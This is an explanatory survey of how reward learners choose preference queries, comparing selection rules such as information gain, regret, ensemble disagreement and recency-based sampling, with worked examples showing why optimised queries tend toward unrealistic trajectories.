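Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing one. For a single question, this follows from the criterion. Their proof for longer sequences assumes that picking the most informative question each time also yields the most information overall, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee. In 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better, and omitting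 it did much more harm than delaying it.

In other simulations, a learner with one demonstration reached the same alignment after 10 questions as a learner without demonstrations did after 30 in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with the Fetch robot. On the Fetch task, however, the learner improved more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and several poor ones made the learner confident in the wrong weights.

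Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch robot in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 questions. They preferred the method with questions and judged that the robot trained this way did the task better (p < 0.05 for both), but they didn't find the method significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question. This study and the simulations that varied the number of demonstrations used volume removal to choose questions, so the results support combining demonstrations with questions but provide no evidence about information gain.

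*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for handling misleading demonstrations. In its example, someone teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps it away from a laptop but gives little attention to how close it gets to people. A learner that treats the demonstration as equally reliable for every feature may infer with high confidence that distance to people matters little, and must then use its first questions to correct the mistake.

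Their learner first estimates which features the demonstrator attended to. It keeps what it learned about those, returns to complete uncertainty about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. The selection rule and the sampled estimate are the same as in 2019, but the learner's uncertainty now lies mostly in the neglected features, so questions about them tend to have the highest information gain. In simulations, this corrected starting belief beat the standard one by up to 30.8 per cent when the learner could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting belief and a short explanation of which features to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

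### What later researchers kept and questioned

Other groups have adopted the criterion. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes it as the state of the art and notes that it outperformed volume removal in alignment and in predicting held-out answers. Myers and colleagues extended it to questions in which people rank several trajectories. They report that volume removal does far worse in practice because it selects questions with noisy, uninformative answers.

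The learner still has to find the pair with the highest information gain. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, keep this criterion but point out that searches over trajectories tend to get stuck at local maxima, while a fixed pool may not contain the best questions. Their learner samples several different weight vectors from its current belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and scores every pair of these trajectories. It also varies the surroundings, such as the terrain a delivery robot has to cross, to find a situation in which people with different weights would want different routes. In their user study, participants reported a lower mental workload than with earlier methods.

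The 2020 paper cites work by Soheil Habibian and others suggesting that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Someone who keeps seeing questions with an obvious answer may conclude that the robot hasn't understood their earlier answers.

A more basic objection is that information gain rewards any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even uncertainty between weights that would make the robot behave the same way. The 2024 paper, citing earlier work by Nils Wilde and others, argues that a different objective may be better for a learner that only needs to behave well.

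## What other selection rules are there, and what does each try to learn?

Choosing questions by information gain can waste some of them on telling apart weights that lead to the same behaviour, so some researchers have designed rules that target behaviour directly. Others have studied how to choose questions when the reward is a neural network, when the machine is still learning to act, or when people answer many questions at once.

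### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

Suppose the car from the earlier example only ever chooses between keeping its speed (A, with features (8, 2)) and slowing down (B, with features (5, 6)). Besides the hurried person (0.8, 0.2) and the cautious one (0.3, 0.7), the learner now considers a very cautious person with weights (0.1, 0.9). The cautious person gives A and B rewards of 3.8 and 5.7, and the very cautious person gives them 2.6 and 5.9, so both want the car to slow down even though their weights differ.

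The learner can ask about A and B, or about C and D, two clips from a different situation. C is a fast trajectory with features (14, 3), and D is a slow one with features (2, 6). All three types are equally likely at the start.

| Query | Hurried person picks first option | Cautious | Very cautious | Information gain (bits) | Agreement on best behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
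| C against D | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The last column is the probability that two candidates drawn at random from the learner's updated belief imply the same choice between A and B. Before any question, it is 0.56. Information gain is slightly higher for C against D, because that query separates the cautious person from the very cautious one, but A against B does far more to settle what the car should do.

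Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose queries by looking for expensive mistakes. The regret of a trajectory is the share of the achievable reward that a person would lose if the robot used it. If the car keeps its speed for a cautious person, it earns 3.8 out of a possible 5.7, a regret of 0.33. If it slows down for a hurried person, it earns 5.2 out of 6.8, a regret of 0.24. The rule scores a pair of candidate weight vectors like this:

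score = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (regret if w₁ is true and the robot learned w₂ + regret if w₂ is true and the robot learned w₁)

The learner finds the pair of vectors with the highest score and shows the person the best trajectory for each. The cautious and very cautious candidates score zero as a pair because mistaking one for the other loses no reward. Pairing the hurried candidate with either one produces the useful question, A against B.

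This rule requires a learner to plan the best trajectory for any weights. In the driving simulator, the optimiser sometimes returned poor solutions, so the researchers also kept a table of sampled trajectories and used one of those whenever it was better. They assumed people answer correctly 85 per cent of the time, however similar the options are.

The problem they wanted to avoid is common, at least in that simulator. When they drew 3,000 random weight vectors, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behaviour clustered around a few values.

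They compared regret with information gain on three simulated tasks, with ten questions each. In the standard driving task, which has four features, the two rules did about equally well. When they added features such as acceleration and distance travelled, information gain made little progress after six questions, while regret brought the car close to the best behaviour in three quarters of the runs. In a navigation task with 19 weights, regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. After eight, the paths learned with information gain were still about 15 per cent worse than the best ones on average. Neither rule had learned the weights well by then, but regret still found good paths.

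Regret also produced easier questions in the standard driving task, where simulated people answered 94 per cent of them correctly, compared with 84 per cent for information gain. This is a side effect of choosing pairs with a large difference in reward. The experiments included neither random selection nor real people, so they show only that regret can beat information gain in simulation.

A learner that targets behaviour in one situation may not learn enough for the next. If the car later has to choose between C and D, the difference between cautious and very cautious people matters again. Wilde and colleagues found that errors in behaviour were strongly correlated between driving situations (0.92). They found no correlation in their navigation task, because each weight described a particular area of the map, and planning one route gives little information about other areas. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's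 later study found a much weaker correlation, so 0.92 may not be typical even for driving.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer decide what counts as a difference that matters. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter. The learner then picks the question after which the remaining candidates should be most similar:

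score = Σ_answer P(answer) × E[f(w, w′) | answer]

Here w and w′ are two independent draws from the belief the learner would have after that answer. Drawing new samples for every possible answer to every query would be slow, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to rewrite the score as

score = Σ_answer E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

Every average now uses the learner's current belief, so one set of samples is enough for all the queries. If f is 1 when two candidates imply the same choice between A and B, and 0 otherwise, this formula gives the last column of the table above. Information gain is also a special case, where f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

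The researchers tested three versions of f. One measures how well each of two reward functions predicts the choices implied by the other. Another is the EPIC distance, which ignores changes to a reward function that can't affect the best policy. The third compares the probabilities that two reward functions assign to a set of trajectories. These trajectories can come from the setting where the machine will work, even if people can only answer questions about another setting.

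In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers checked whether the learned reward suited a different model of arm. All three versions of the rule did better than information gain. Versions of the rule also did best in a synthetic task with 15 features and in a task where the learner asked about comments on a veterinary forum and then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. The largest improvement was 85 per cent. Simulated people answered all the questions, and the comparison again left out random selection. The rule also requires a sensible f, which isn't always obvious. On the forum task, the version based on predicted choices eventually scored best even on the measure another version was designed to optimise.

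### Measuring uncertainty with several neural networks

The rules so far work best when the reward has at most a few dozen weights. A neural network may have thousands or millions, and sampling accurately from a belief over all of them is usually too slow. The common substitute is to train a small group of networks, called an ensemble, and ask people to compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most.

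Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this method to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn to act by trial and error. They trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the answers so far. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each network predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most across the three networks.

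Suppose the three networks give the first clip a 90, 80 and 10 per cent chance of winning. The variance is 0.13, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 50 per cent, the variance is zero, even though the answer is unpredictable. Every network gives two identical clips the same reward and predicts 50 per cent, so this rule avoids the worst flaw of volume removal. Some researchers count only which clip each network favours. Predictions of 51 and 49 per cent then count as opposite votes, so this version can pick pairs people cannot tell apart.

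With 700 human comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds, the overall system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. But on some tasks, it performed better when Christiano and colleagues replaced their selection rule with random selection. They called the rule a crude approximation and said it would be better to choose comparisons by the expected value of the information each answer would provide.

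Clip length had a clearer effect. People's comparisons of longer clips were much more useful per question, though less useful per frame. *LEMUR* (2026), which studies learning from people with conflicting preferences, supports this. It compared random selection with a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule gave only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour in each query mattered significantly more than which clips the learner chose.

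*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compares disagreement, information gain and random selection when both the questions and the final behaviour have to come from recorded data. Using recorded data is helpful when practising in the real world would be dangerous and no accurate simulator exists.

The researchers first found that, on many standard tasks, a machine trained on recorded data did about as well when they replaced the true rewards with zeros or a constant. A simulated one-legged hopper, for example, scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with a constant. If the recordings already show good behaviour, the machine can mostly copy them, so its success is weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward. The researchers therefore focused on five tasks where meaningless rewards made performance substantially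 worse.

The table shows an ensemble's results on those five tasks. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of behaviour learned from the true reward, and 0 means performance equal to that of random actions.

| Task | Random selection | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
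| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement worked better than random selection on four tasks and worse on the fifth, merging traffic, although the paper's discussion says it did better on all five. Choosing by information gain was clearly better than random selection on two tasks, slightly better on one and worse on two. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

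Shin and colleagues also tried dropout, which takes less compute because it trains one network and switches off random parts of it to get varied predictions. With dropout, the two selection rules beat random selection in only one of ten comparisons on the same tasks. A poor uncertainty estimate evidently limits how well a selection rule can work. In a pilot study, six people answered questions about the medium maze, and disagreement again did best, with a raw score of 123 against 135 for the true reward. The learner could choose only among 100 random questions that each person had already answered, so the pilot tested which answers were useful, not whether people could answer newly selected questions.

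### Tracking uncertainty in fewer dimensions

Ensembles take a lot of computation because each network must be trained separately, and five networks provide only five samples of what the reward might be. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which gets many more samples from one network. It relies on an earlier observation that a network can often solve a task when its parameters vary in far fewer directions than it has parameters.

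1. The learner trains a reward network on eight answered questions and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary. The learner can then describe each candidate network as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the last snapshot, A contains the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. An extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track moving objects, maintains a best guess of z and a table of how uncertain its entries are. After each answer, it adjusts the guess according to the difference between the predicted and actual answers.
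4. The learner draws 100 versions of z, converts each into a full network, and uses their predictions to estimate information gain.

The table is manageable because 200 dimensions need only 40,000 entries, whereas a network with 5,000 parameters would need 25 million. The filter also learns from each answer once, without retraining on earlier ones. But it assumes the belief has a single peak, which suits one person better than a group with conflicting preferences. Its performance was also sensitive to the noise levels the researchers set in advance.

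The tests of PreferenceEKF covered 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per run from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Simulated people made mistakes on about 5 to 15 per cent of the questions. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers better than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network. It did about as well as a method that uses a random walk to sample the parameters of the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble.

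It is less clear whether choosing its questions helped. The table shows the average advantage of selecting questions by information gain rather than at random for each method, measured by how quickly and how well the model learned to predict held-out answers.

| Method | Advantage over random selection | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | p = 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | p < 0.001 |
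| Dropout | −0.02 | p = 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | p = 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | p < 0.001 |

Zhou and Biyik conclude that PreferenceEKF performs about as well with random questions as with chosen ones. On the same scale, it was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble when both used chosen questions, so with random questions it must have been about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble with chosen ones. In these experiments, a better way of learning from answers helped more than a better way of choosing questions.

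The choice of rule still mattered. When the researchers replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling beat random selection. The entropy rule picks the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict, so it shares the basic flaw of volume removal.

Two further results limit the practical value of the gains. Control policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly whichever method had produced the reward. The problem Shin and colleagues found may partly explain this, since many of the tasks came from the same benchmark. More worryingly, when the researchers used real comparisons from crowd workers, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, which none of the methods could represent well. Many developers collect answers under these same conditions.

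### Asking about what the machine does now

A policy is the rule a machine uses to pick its actions. The experiments with recorded data used a fixed pool of clips, but a machine that learns by trial and error adds to its pool as its policy changes. Many such machines store past experience in a replay buffer so that they can learn from it repeatedly. If the learner selects questions from the whole buffer, it may show people clumsy behaviour that the machine stopped producing long ago.

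Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why elaborate selection rules often did only slightly better than random selection in earlier work by Borja Ibarz, Kimin Lee and others. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), however, uses disagreement in all its experiments because it reliably led to the best policies in a comparison by Lee and others. Both descriptions could be fair if the advantage was small but consistent.

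Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a square from one corner to the other. The learner could ask only eight questions, each comparing two five-step clips. When it chose clips at random or by disagreement, many came from places the current policy rarely visited. The answers could improve the reward function there but did little to help the agent with its next attempt.

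Another rule selects questions at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. This needs no ensemble and almost no extra computation. In the crossing task, it led to much faster learning than selecting by disagreement or at random from the whole buffer.

The researchers justify this with a bound on the error in the agent's estimates of future reward. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average in the situations the policy visits, and the agent's own calculations add an average error of at most α. The total average error is then at most

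ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 100ε + α. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in it. However, the bound concerns only how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover a much better policy elsewhere, which may require accurate rewards for unfamiliar behaviour.

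The full method, QPA, also draws half of the agent's training experience from the recent trajectories and turns each answered question into 20 pairs of shorter clips for training the reward network. The researchers compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, two existing methods that select questions by disagreement. The first three rows of the table give average scores over five runs, and the last row gives success rates.

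| Task and number of questions | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three on every task, but results varied a lot between runs, and its lead over PEBBLE in opening a door was small. These figures combine the effects of all three changes, so the researchers also tested the selection rule by adding it alone to PEBBLE. Performance improved considerably on all three tasks they tried, and the selected clips were much more typical of the current policy. To see whether more variety would help, they also drew 20 or 50 per cent of QPA's questions from the whole buffer on some locomotion tasks, and performance fell.

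The 2017 experiments fit this explanation. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh experience, so their clips already came from recent policies. When they collected all the answers at the start of training, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that learn from fresh experience avoid query-policy misalignment, though such algorithms need much more experience to learn.

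A trajectory's age is only a rough guide to its relevance, since an old one may still resemble what the machine does now. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring relevance directly. For each stored trajectory, the learner adds up the log probabilities that the current policy would take the recorded actions. It ignores trajectories whose total is below average and samples the others in proportion to how far their totals are above it.

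The learner cuts the sampled trajectories into clips, pairs them at random and discards any pair for which all the reward networks predict the same winner. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability that the first clip wins. Predictions of 90, 80 and 10 per cent give a gap of 80 percentage points, while predictions of 52, 51 and 49 per cent give a gap of 3. Near-ties like the second pair rank low, even though the networks disagree about the winner.

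In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, Feng and colleagues report that DUO could outperform existing methods with the same number of questions or fewer, and that each part of the method contributed. DUO also remained effective when simulated people answered irrationally. Like QPA, it assumes that a policy improves fastest when people judge behavior similar to what it already does. This seems reasonable for a policy that is improving steadily, but it could be a problem for one that keeps repeating the same poor behavior.

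### Choosing several questions at once

Most of these rules are easiest to describe as choosing one question at a time, but learners often choose questions in batches to save computing time. Retraining a set of neural networks after every answer would be especially slow. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, for example, each session had between 10 and 100 questions.

The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the questions with the highest individual scores, as Christiano and colleagues did and as the 2024 paper on dynamics-aware rewards does. But this method scores each question as if it were the only one the learner will ask. If one pair of clips scores highly, a nearly identical pair will too, so the batch can fill up with versions of the same question.

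In the original two-driver example, comparing A with B has an information gain of 0.39 bits. Asking that question twice appears to provide 0.79 bits but actually provides only 0.60. Even 0.60 is optimistic, because the response model assumes that any error in the second answer is independent of the first. A real person would probably repeat their first answer, which would teach the learner almost nothing. Random batches avoid much of this repetition by chance, which may help explain why they are hard to beat.

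Finding the best possible batch would require scoring every set of questions, and a pool of 1,000 questions has more than 10²³ possible batches of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore developed approximations that balance the value of individual questions against the variety of the batch. They describe each question by the difference between the features of its two trajectories, so A against B becomes (3, −4), for example, and C against D becomes (12, −3). Questions with similar differences probably provide similar information. One of their methods, based on K-medoids clustering, groups similar questions and selects the most central one from each group.

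DUO compares questions by how the predicted rewards of their two clips differ at each moment, because neural-network rewards have no short list of features to compare. It uses k-means clustering to group questions whose sequences of differences are similar, then asks the question closest to the centre of each group. It chooses the number of groups by finding the point where adding another would no longer make the groups much tighter.

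Either approach depends on a good measure of similarity. Two questions may look different because of a detail nobody cares about, or look alike even though people would judge them for different reasons. A batch also loses some of the benefit of adapting to answers, since the tenth question is chosen before the first nine are answered. Larger batches save computing time but rely on older information, so the best size depends on how long each update takes and how many questions the person is willing to answer.

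## Why do selection rules produce unrealistic queries?

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki et al., 2021) shows a driving query that a learner selected by information gain. The person must choose how a blue car should behave around a red one. In the first option, the blue car repeatedly crashes into the red car. In the second, it drives off the road and reverses until it is level with its starting point.

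The first option does very badly on collision avoidance, and the second does very badly on lane keeping. Either choice shows the learner which failure the person minds more, and so which weight is probably larger.

But hardly anyone drives in either of these ways, and a passenger is unlikely to face this choice. The red car also follows the same path in every query, so it carries on after each crash as though nothing had happened. Katz and colleagues point out that neither information gain nor volume removal directly favours queries that show realistic behaviour.

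### Why extreme behaviour scores well

For a given belief and response model, a query's score depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' features. No term measures whether the behaviour is plausible. Two pairs of trajectories with the same feature difference get the same score, even if one shows ordinary overtaking and the other shows cars sliding sideways along the verge.

That explains why a learner doesn't avoid strange queries, but information gain also pushes it towards them. Suppose there are only two features, collision avoidance and lane keeping, and a trajectory loses points on each for bad driving. The person is equally likely to be either of two types. One cares more about avoiding collisions, with weights (0.75, 0.25), and the other cares more about keeping in lane, with weights (0.25, 0.75).

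In a mild query, option A loses 2 points on collision avoidance by passing too close to the other car, and option B loses 2 points on lane keeping by drifting over the line. The first type gives A a reward of −1.5 and B a reward of −0.5, a gap of −1. For the second type, the gap is +1. The table shows what happens when both options get worse.

| Points each option loses | Reward gaps | Chance of picking the preferred option | Information gain (bits) |
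|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 and +1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 6 | −3 and +3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 10 | −5 and +5 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 20 | −10 and +10 | Over 99.9% | 0.999 |

The learner starts with even odds on the answer in every row, so its uncertainty is always 1 bit. Making both options worse leaves that unchanged but makes the person surer which one they prefer, which raises the information gain. The logistic model treats a choice between two disasters as an easy question, although real people can find very dissimilar options hard to compare. Volume removal gives all four rows the same score, so it favors neither the crash nor the near miss.

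Information gain favours extreme trade-offs, in which each option is terrible in its own way, as in the blue car's two choices. It doesn't favour every kind of extreme. If both types prefer the same option, with gaps of +1 and +3, the question provides 0.07 bits, and doubling the gaps reduces this to 0.05. In the model that Katz and colleagues use, a trajectory's features are also totals over all its time steps, so crashing repeatedly changes the total more than crashing once.

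The advantage of extreme queries shrinks as the answers become more certain. Going from 2 points to 6 adds 0.56 bits, but going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.06. If the designer assumes that people are very reliable, the learner therefore gains less from showing crashes, because mild queries already provide nearly a full bit. If the designer assumes that people never err, extreme and mild versions of the same trade-off are equally informative.

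Selection rules can also produce unrealistic queries when the learner starts without knowledge that every driver has. A uniform initial distribution over the weights assigns equal probability to a person wanting collisions and wanting to avoid them. A query comparing a crash with a normal drive can then provide a lot of information. Katz and colleagues ruled out a preference for collisions in their experiments by designing every feature so that higher values are better and allowing no negative weights. These constraints make the answer to that query predictable, but they don't determine whether crashing is worse than leaving the road.

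Selection rules score each pair of trajectories by how useful the contrast between them is, so a pair can score well even if neither trajectory is good by anyone's standards.

### Evidence from choosing which items to label

The same tendency appears in classification, where a learner chooses which items a person should label. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that information gain about a model's parameters ignores which inputs the model will be used on. In a two-dimensional demonstration, this score rose with distance from the existing data, so the learner picked a point far from all of it.

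They also varied the size of the pool from 100 items to 100,000 without changing where the items came from. The larger the pool, the less accurate the resulting model was. A larger pool contains more obscure items, and the rule tended to select them.

For flexible models, the mismatch can be complete. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to predict a curve between 0 and 1, but the learner measures it at M, 2M, 3M, and so on up to M². As M grows, the total information about the curve approaches infinity, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

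This evidence applies less directly to a reward that is a weighted sum. In linear models, as Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge, learning the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere. If a person weighs collisions against lane keeping the same way in a crash as in ordinary traffic, the learner can apply what it learned from the crash to ordinary traffic. This is also why the mathematics includes no penalty for unrealistic queries.

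The effect of pool size on how extreme the queries are probably does carry over. Suppose the difference in some feature between two random trajectories follows a bell curve. The largest difference among 100 pairs is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest among 500,000 pairs is about 4.7. A larger pool therefore gives the learner questions that score higher under its selection rule, but many of them will be stranger.

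### Impossible, senseless and incoherent queries

Some unrealistic queries show things that can't happen, such as a car that jumps ten metres from one moment to the next. These can arise when the learner chooses each state in a trajectory separately, but not when a dynamics model calculates the states, as in the method of Sadigh and colleagues.

The behavior in the query with the blue car is senseless, although a real car could do all of it. Constraining the learner to obey the dynamics therefore removes impossible trajectories but not senseless ones like these.

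Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) noticed this problem in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, while modelling how small passenger aircraft would land in cities. They wanted an expert to compare possible landings and say which looked more realistic. Volume removal doesn't reward realism, and they considered this most troublesome when designers already know a lot about proper behaviour. For example, they knew that the aircraft should land, but found it difficult to build this into the optimisation.

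The researchers instead built queries from behaviour that was optimal under different reward functions. Some aircraft in the initial tests still slowed down so much that they began to fly backwards, and the researchers had to add a penalty for this. Optimising a reward can also produce senseless behaviour if the reward leaves out something that seemed too obvious to include.

Choosing queries from a pool doesn't make them realistic if the pool comes from random actions. Bıyık and colleagues generated their 500,000 pairs from random actions for the 2019 simulations. In the driving simulator, a trajectory has five steering values. If each is uniformly random, the chance that all five fall within the middle tenth of the range is 1 in 100,000. A pool of a million trajectories would then contain about ten in which the car steers nearly straight, and the chance that even one of the 500,000 pairs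 contains two of them is about 1 in 20,000. Sensible drivers also change lanes and make corrections, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But most of the trajectories must still show a car swerving for no reason, and the selection rule picks the pairs with the most useful contrasts from this pool.

A third fault can appear when the learner has no simulator and relies on a neural network to generate trajectories or images. The network learns from examples, but the learner can search for inputs that make it produce something unlike any of them, which may be a blur that doesn't depict any situation. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, warn that queries can become incomprehensible to the person if the learner maximises informativeness alone. Enforcing the dynamics helps less here, because the network only approximates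 them, and a sequence that satisfies the approximation may still be unreadable.

### Handwritten digits in 1992

Incoherent queries were a problem long before neural networks could generate convincing images. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum published an experiment in which a computer learned to distinguish handwritten digits using people's answers to questions about images it had constructed.

The method came from Baum and Lang's earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The learner starts with two examples from different classes and asks for the class of the point halfway between them. The answer shows which half of the line between them contains the boundary, so the learner next asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten answers narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original distance. After finding enough points on a flat boundary,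 the learner can calculate its position exactly.

This worked well when a computer supplied the answers. On two large artificial problems, the method reached 99 per cent accuracy in an hour and a half. Ordinary neural-network training had run for 150 hours on such problems and still fitted only 90 per cent of its training examples.

With images, however, the halfway point between a 5 and a 7 is a blend of the two. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe a typical query as a random-looking blur and report that people answered very inconsistently. They consider this normal because psychologists have found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a category ends.

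*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes Lang and Baum's experiment more fully. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to label one blended image after another, so they let each person move through the range of images with a mouse and click on one that seemed only just recognisable. The learner used these clicks to draw a boundary between the two digits.

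Three standard algorithms that learned from additional real examples all did better. A much simpler method, which took one image of each digit and put the boundary exactly halfway between them, also did better. That method used no clicks, so the learner would have done better without them. Only a randomly angled boundary through the midpoint did worse.

The experiment became a standard argument against letting learners construct their own questions, and many researchers switched to having learners choose from existing examples. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) gives the example of an image that fuses a 3 with a 5, and argues that constructed queries for text classification or speech recognition are also unlikely to mean anything to people.

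Bary thinks researchers drew too strong a conclusion. Finding the exact edge between two digits is an unnatural task, and other kinds of constructed question might have suited people better. The learner also had no additional real examples to combine with the answers. These are good objections, since the experiment shows only that one kind of synthesised query failed badly with people. Synthesis also still has theoretical appeal. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, are still studying why some problems can be much easier or harder to learn when the learner can construct any query than when it must choose from a pool.

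The digit images and the driving query were also unrealistic for opposite reasons. The digit learner searched for the boundary between two categories, so its queries were ambiguous as well as unrealistic. Information gain with a logistic response model avoids near-ties by moving towards extreme queries. Modelling people's errors can therefore remove the ambiguity without making the queries realistic.

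### How common the problem is

Mathematically, a learner that maximises information gain under the logistic model has an incentive to choose extreme trade-offs whenever they are available. How much this affects its queries depends on the features, the limits on the actions, the size of the pool and how reliable the person is assumed to be. If the pool consists of random actions, most queries will look odd simply because of how the researchers built the pool.

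The evidence for other methods is mainly examples. Katz and colleagues illustrate the problem with one pair of trajectories and don't report how many of the queries selected by information gain were similarly strange. The aircraft study mentions backwards flight in its initial tests but also gives no count. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users, which look up the correct label and so can't be confused by an incomprehensible image.

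In their user studies, Bıyık and colleagues came closest to measuring the problem with real people, but they asked participants whether the choices were easy and whether the options were easy to tell apart. A person could answer yes to both questions when comparing a car that crashes with a car that reverses off the road. To count unrealistic queries, people would have to judge separately how plausible each trajectory looks, perhaps without knowing which rule selected it.

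Some researchers clearly expect strange behaviour. Merker and colleagues showed their queries in simulation because a real robot could not safely carry out arbitrary trajectories without a safety filter. The precaution is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how many of the selected trajectories were actually dangerous or implausible.

In the user study by Katz and colleagues, fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions. To keep the queries realistic, the learner had optimised every trajectory for some set of weights. One participant still chose many trajectories in which the car drove backwards. The best trajectory that the researchers calculated from that person's answers and the four original features began with the car reversing.

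## How can queries be kept realistic?

One way to avoid choices like the one between crashing and reversing off the road is to show people only trajectories that are optimal under some plausible reward function. Neither a driver who cares mostly about speed nor one who cares mostly about safety would repeatedly ram the same car.

### Showing the best trajectory for each of two reward functions

Katz and colleagues used this approach in their 2021 driving study. For each query, the learner goes through four steps:

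1. It draws sample weight vectors from its current belief.
2. It picks the two samples, wᵢ and wⱼ, that have the highest score as a pair.
3. It searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under each vector, starting from ten random points and keeping the best result.
4. It shows the person the two trajectories and updates its belief after the answer.

The score in step 2 is

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

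where p(w) is the probability of a weight vector under the current belief, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and μ is a number that the designer sets. The probability term favours weights that the person might really have. The distance term favours weights that are different enough for the person to tell the two trajectories apart.

The choice of μ matters a lot. Suppose the learner thinks the person is hurried with probability 0.2, cautious with probability 0.5 and very cautious with probability 0.3. As before, the weights on speed and distance are (0.8, 0.2) for a hurried person, (0.3, 0.7) for a cautious person and (0.1, 0.9) for a very cautious person.

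| Pair | Product of probabilities | Distance | Score if μ = 0.05 | Score if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and cautious | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Cautious and very cautious | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Hurried and very cautious | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.05 |

If μ is 0.05, the learner picks the cautious and very cautious types. When the car can only keep its speed or slow down, both types want it to slow down, so the query would show the same trajectory twice. If μ is 1, the learner picks the hurried and very cautious types, and the person sees two different trajectories. The score measures how far apart the weights are, not how differently the car would behave, so a large μ makes a useful query likely but doesn't guarantee one. The regret rule of Wilde and colleagues, which also shows optimal trajectories, avoids this problem by scoring the behaviour.

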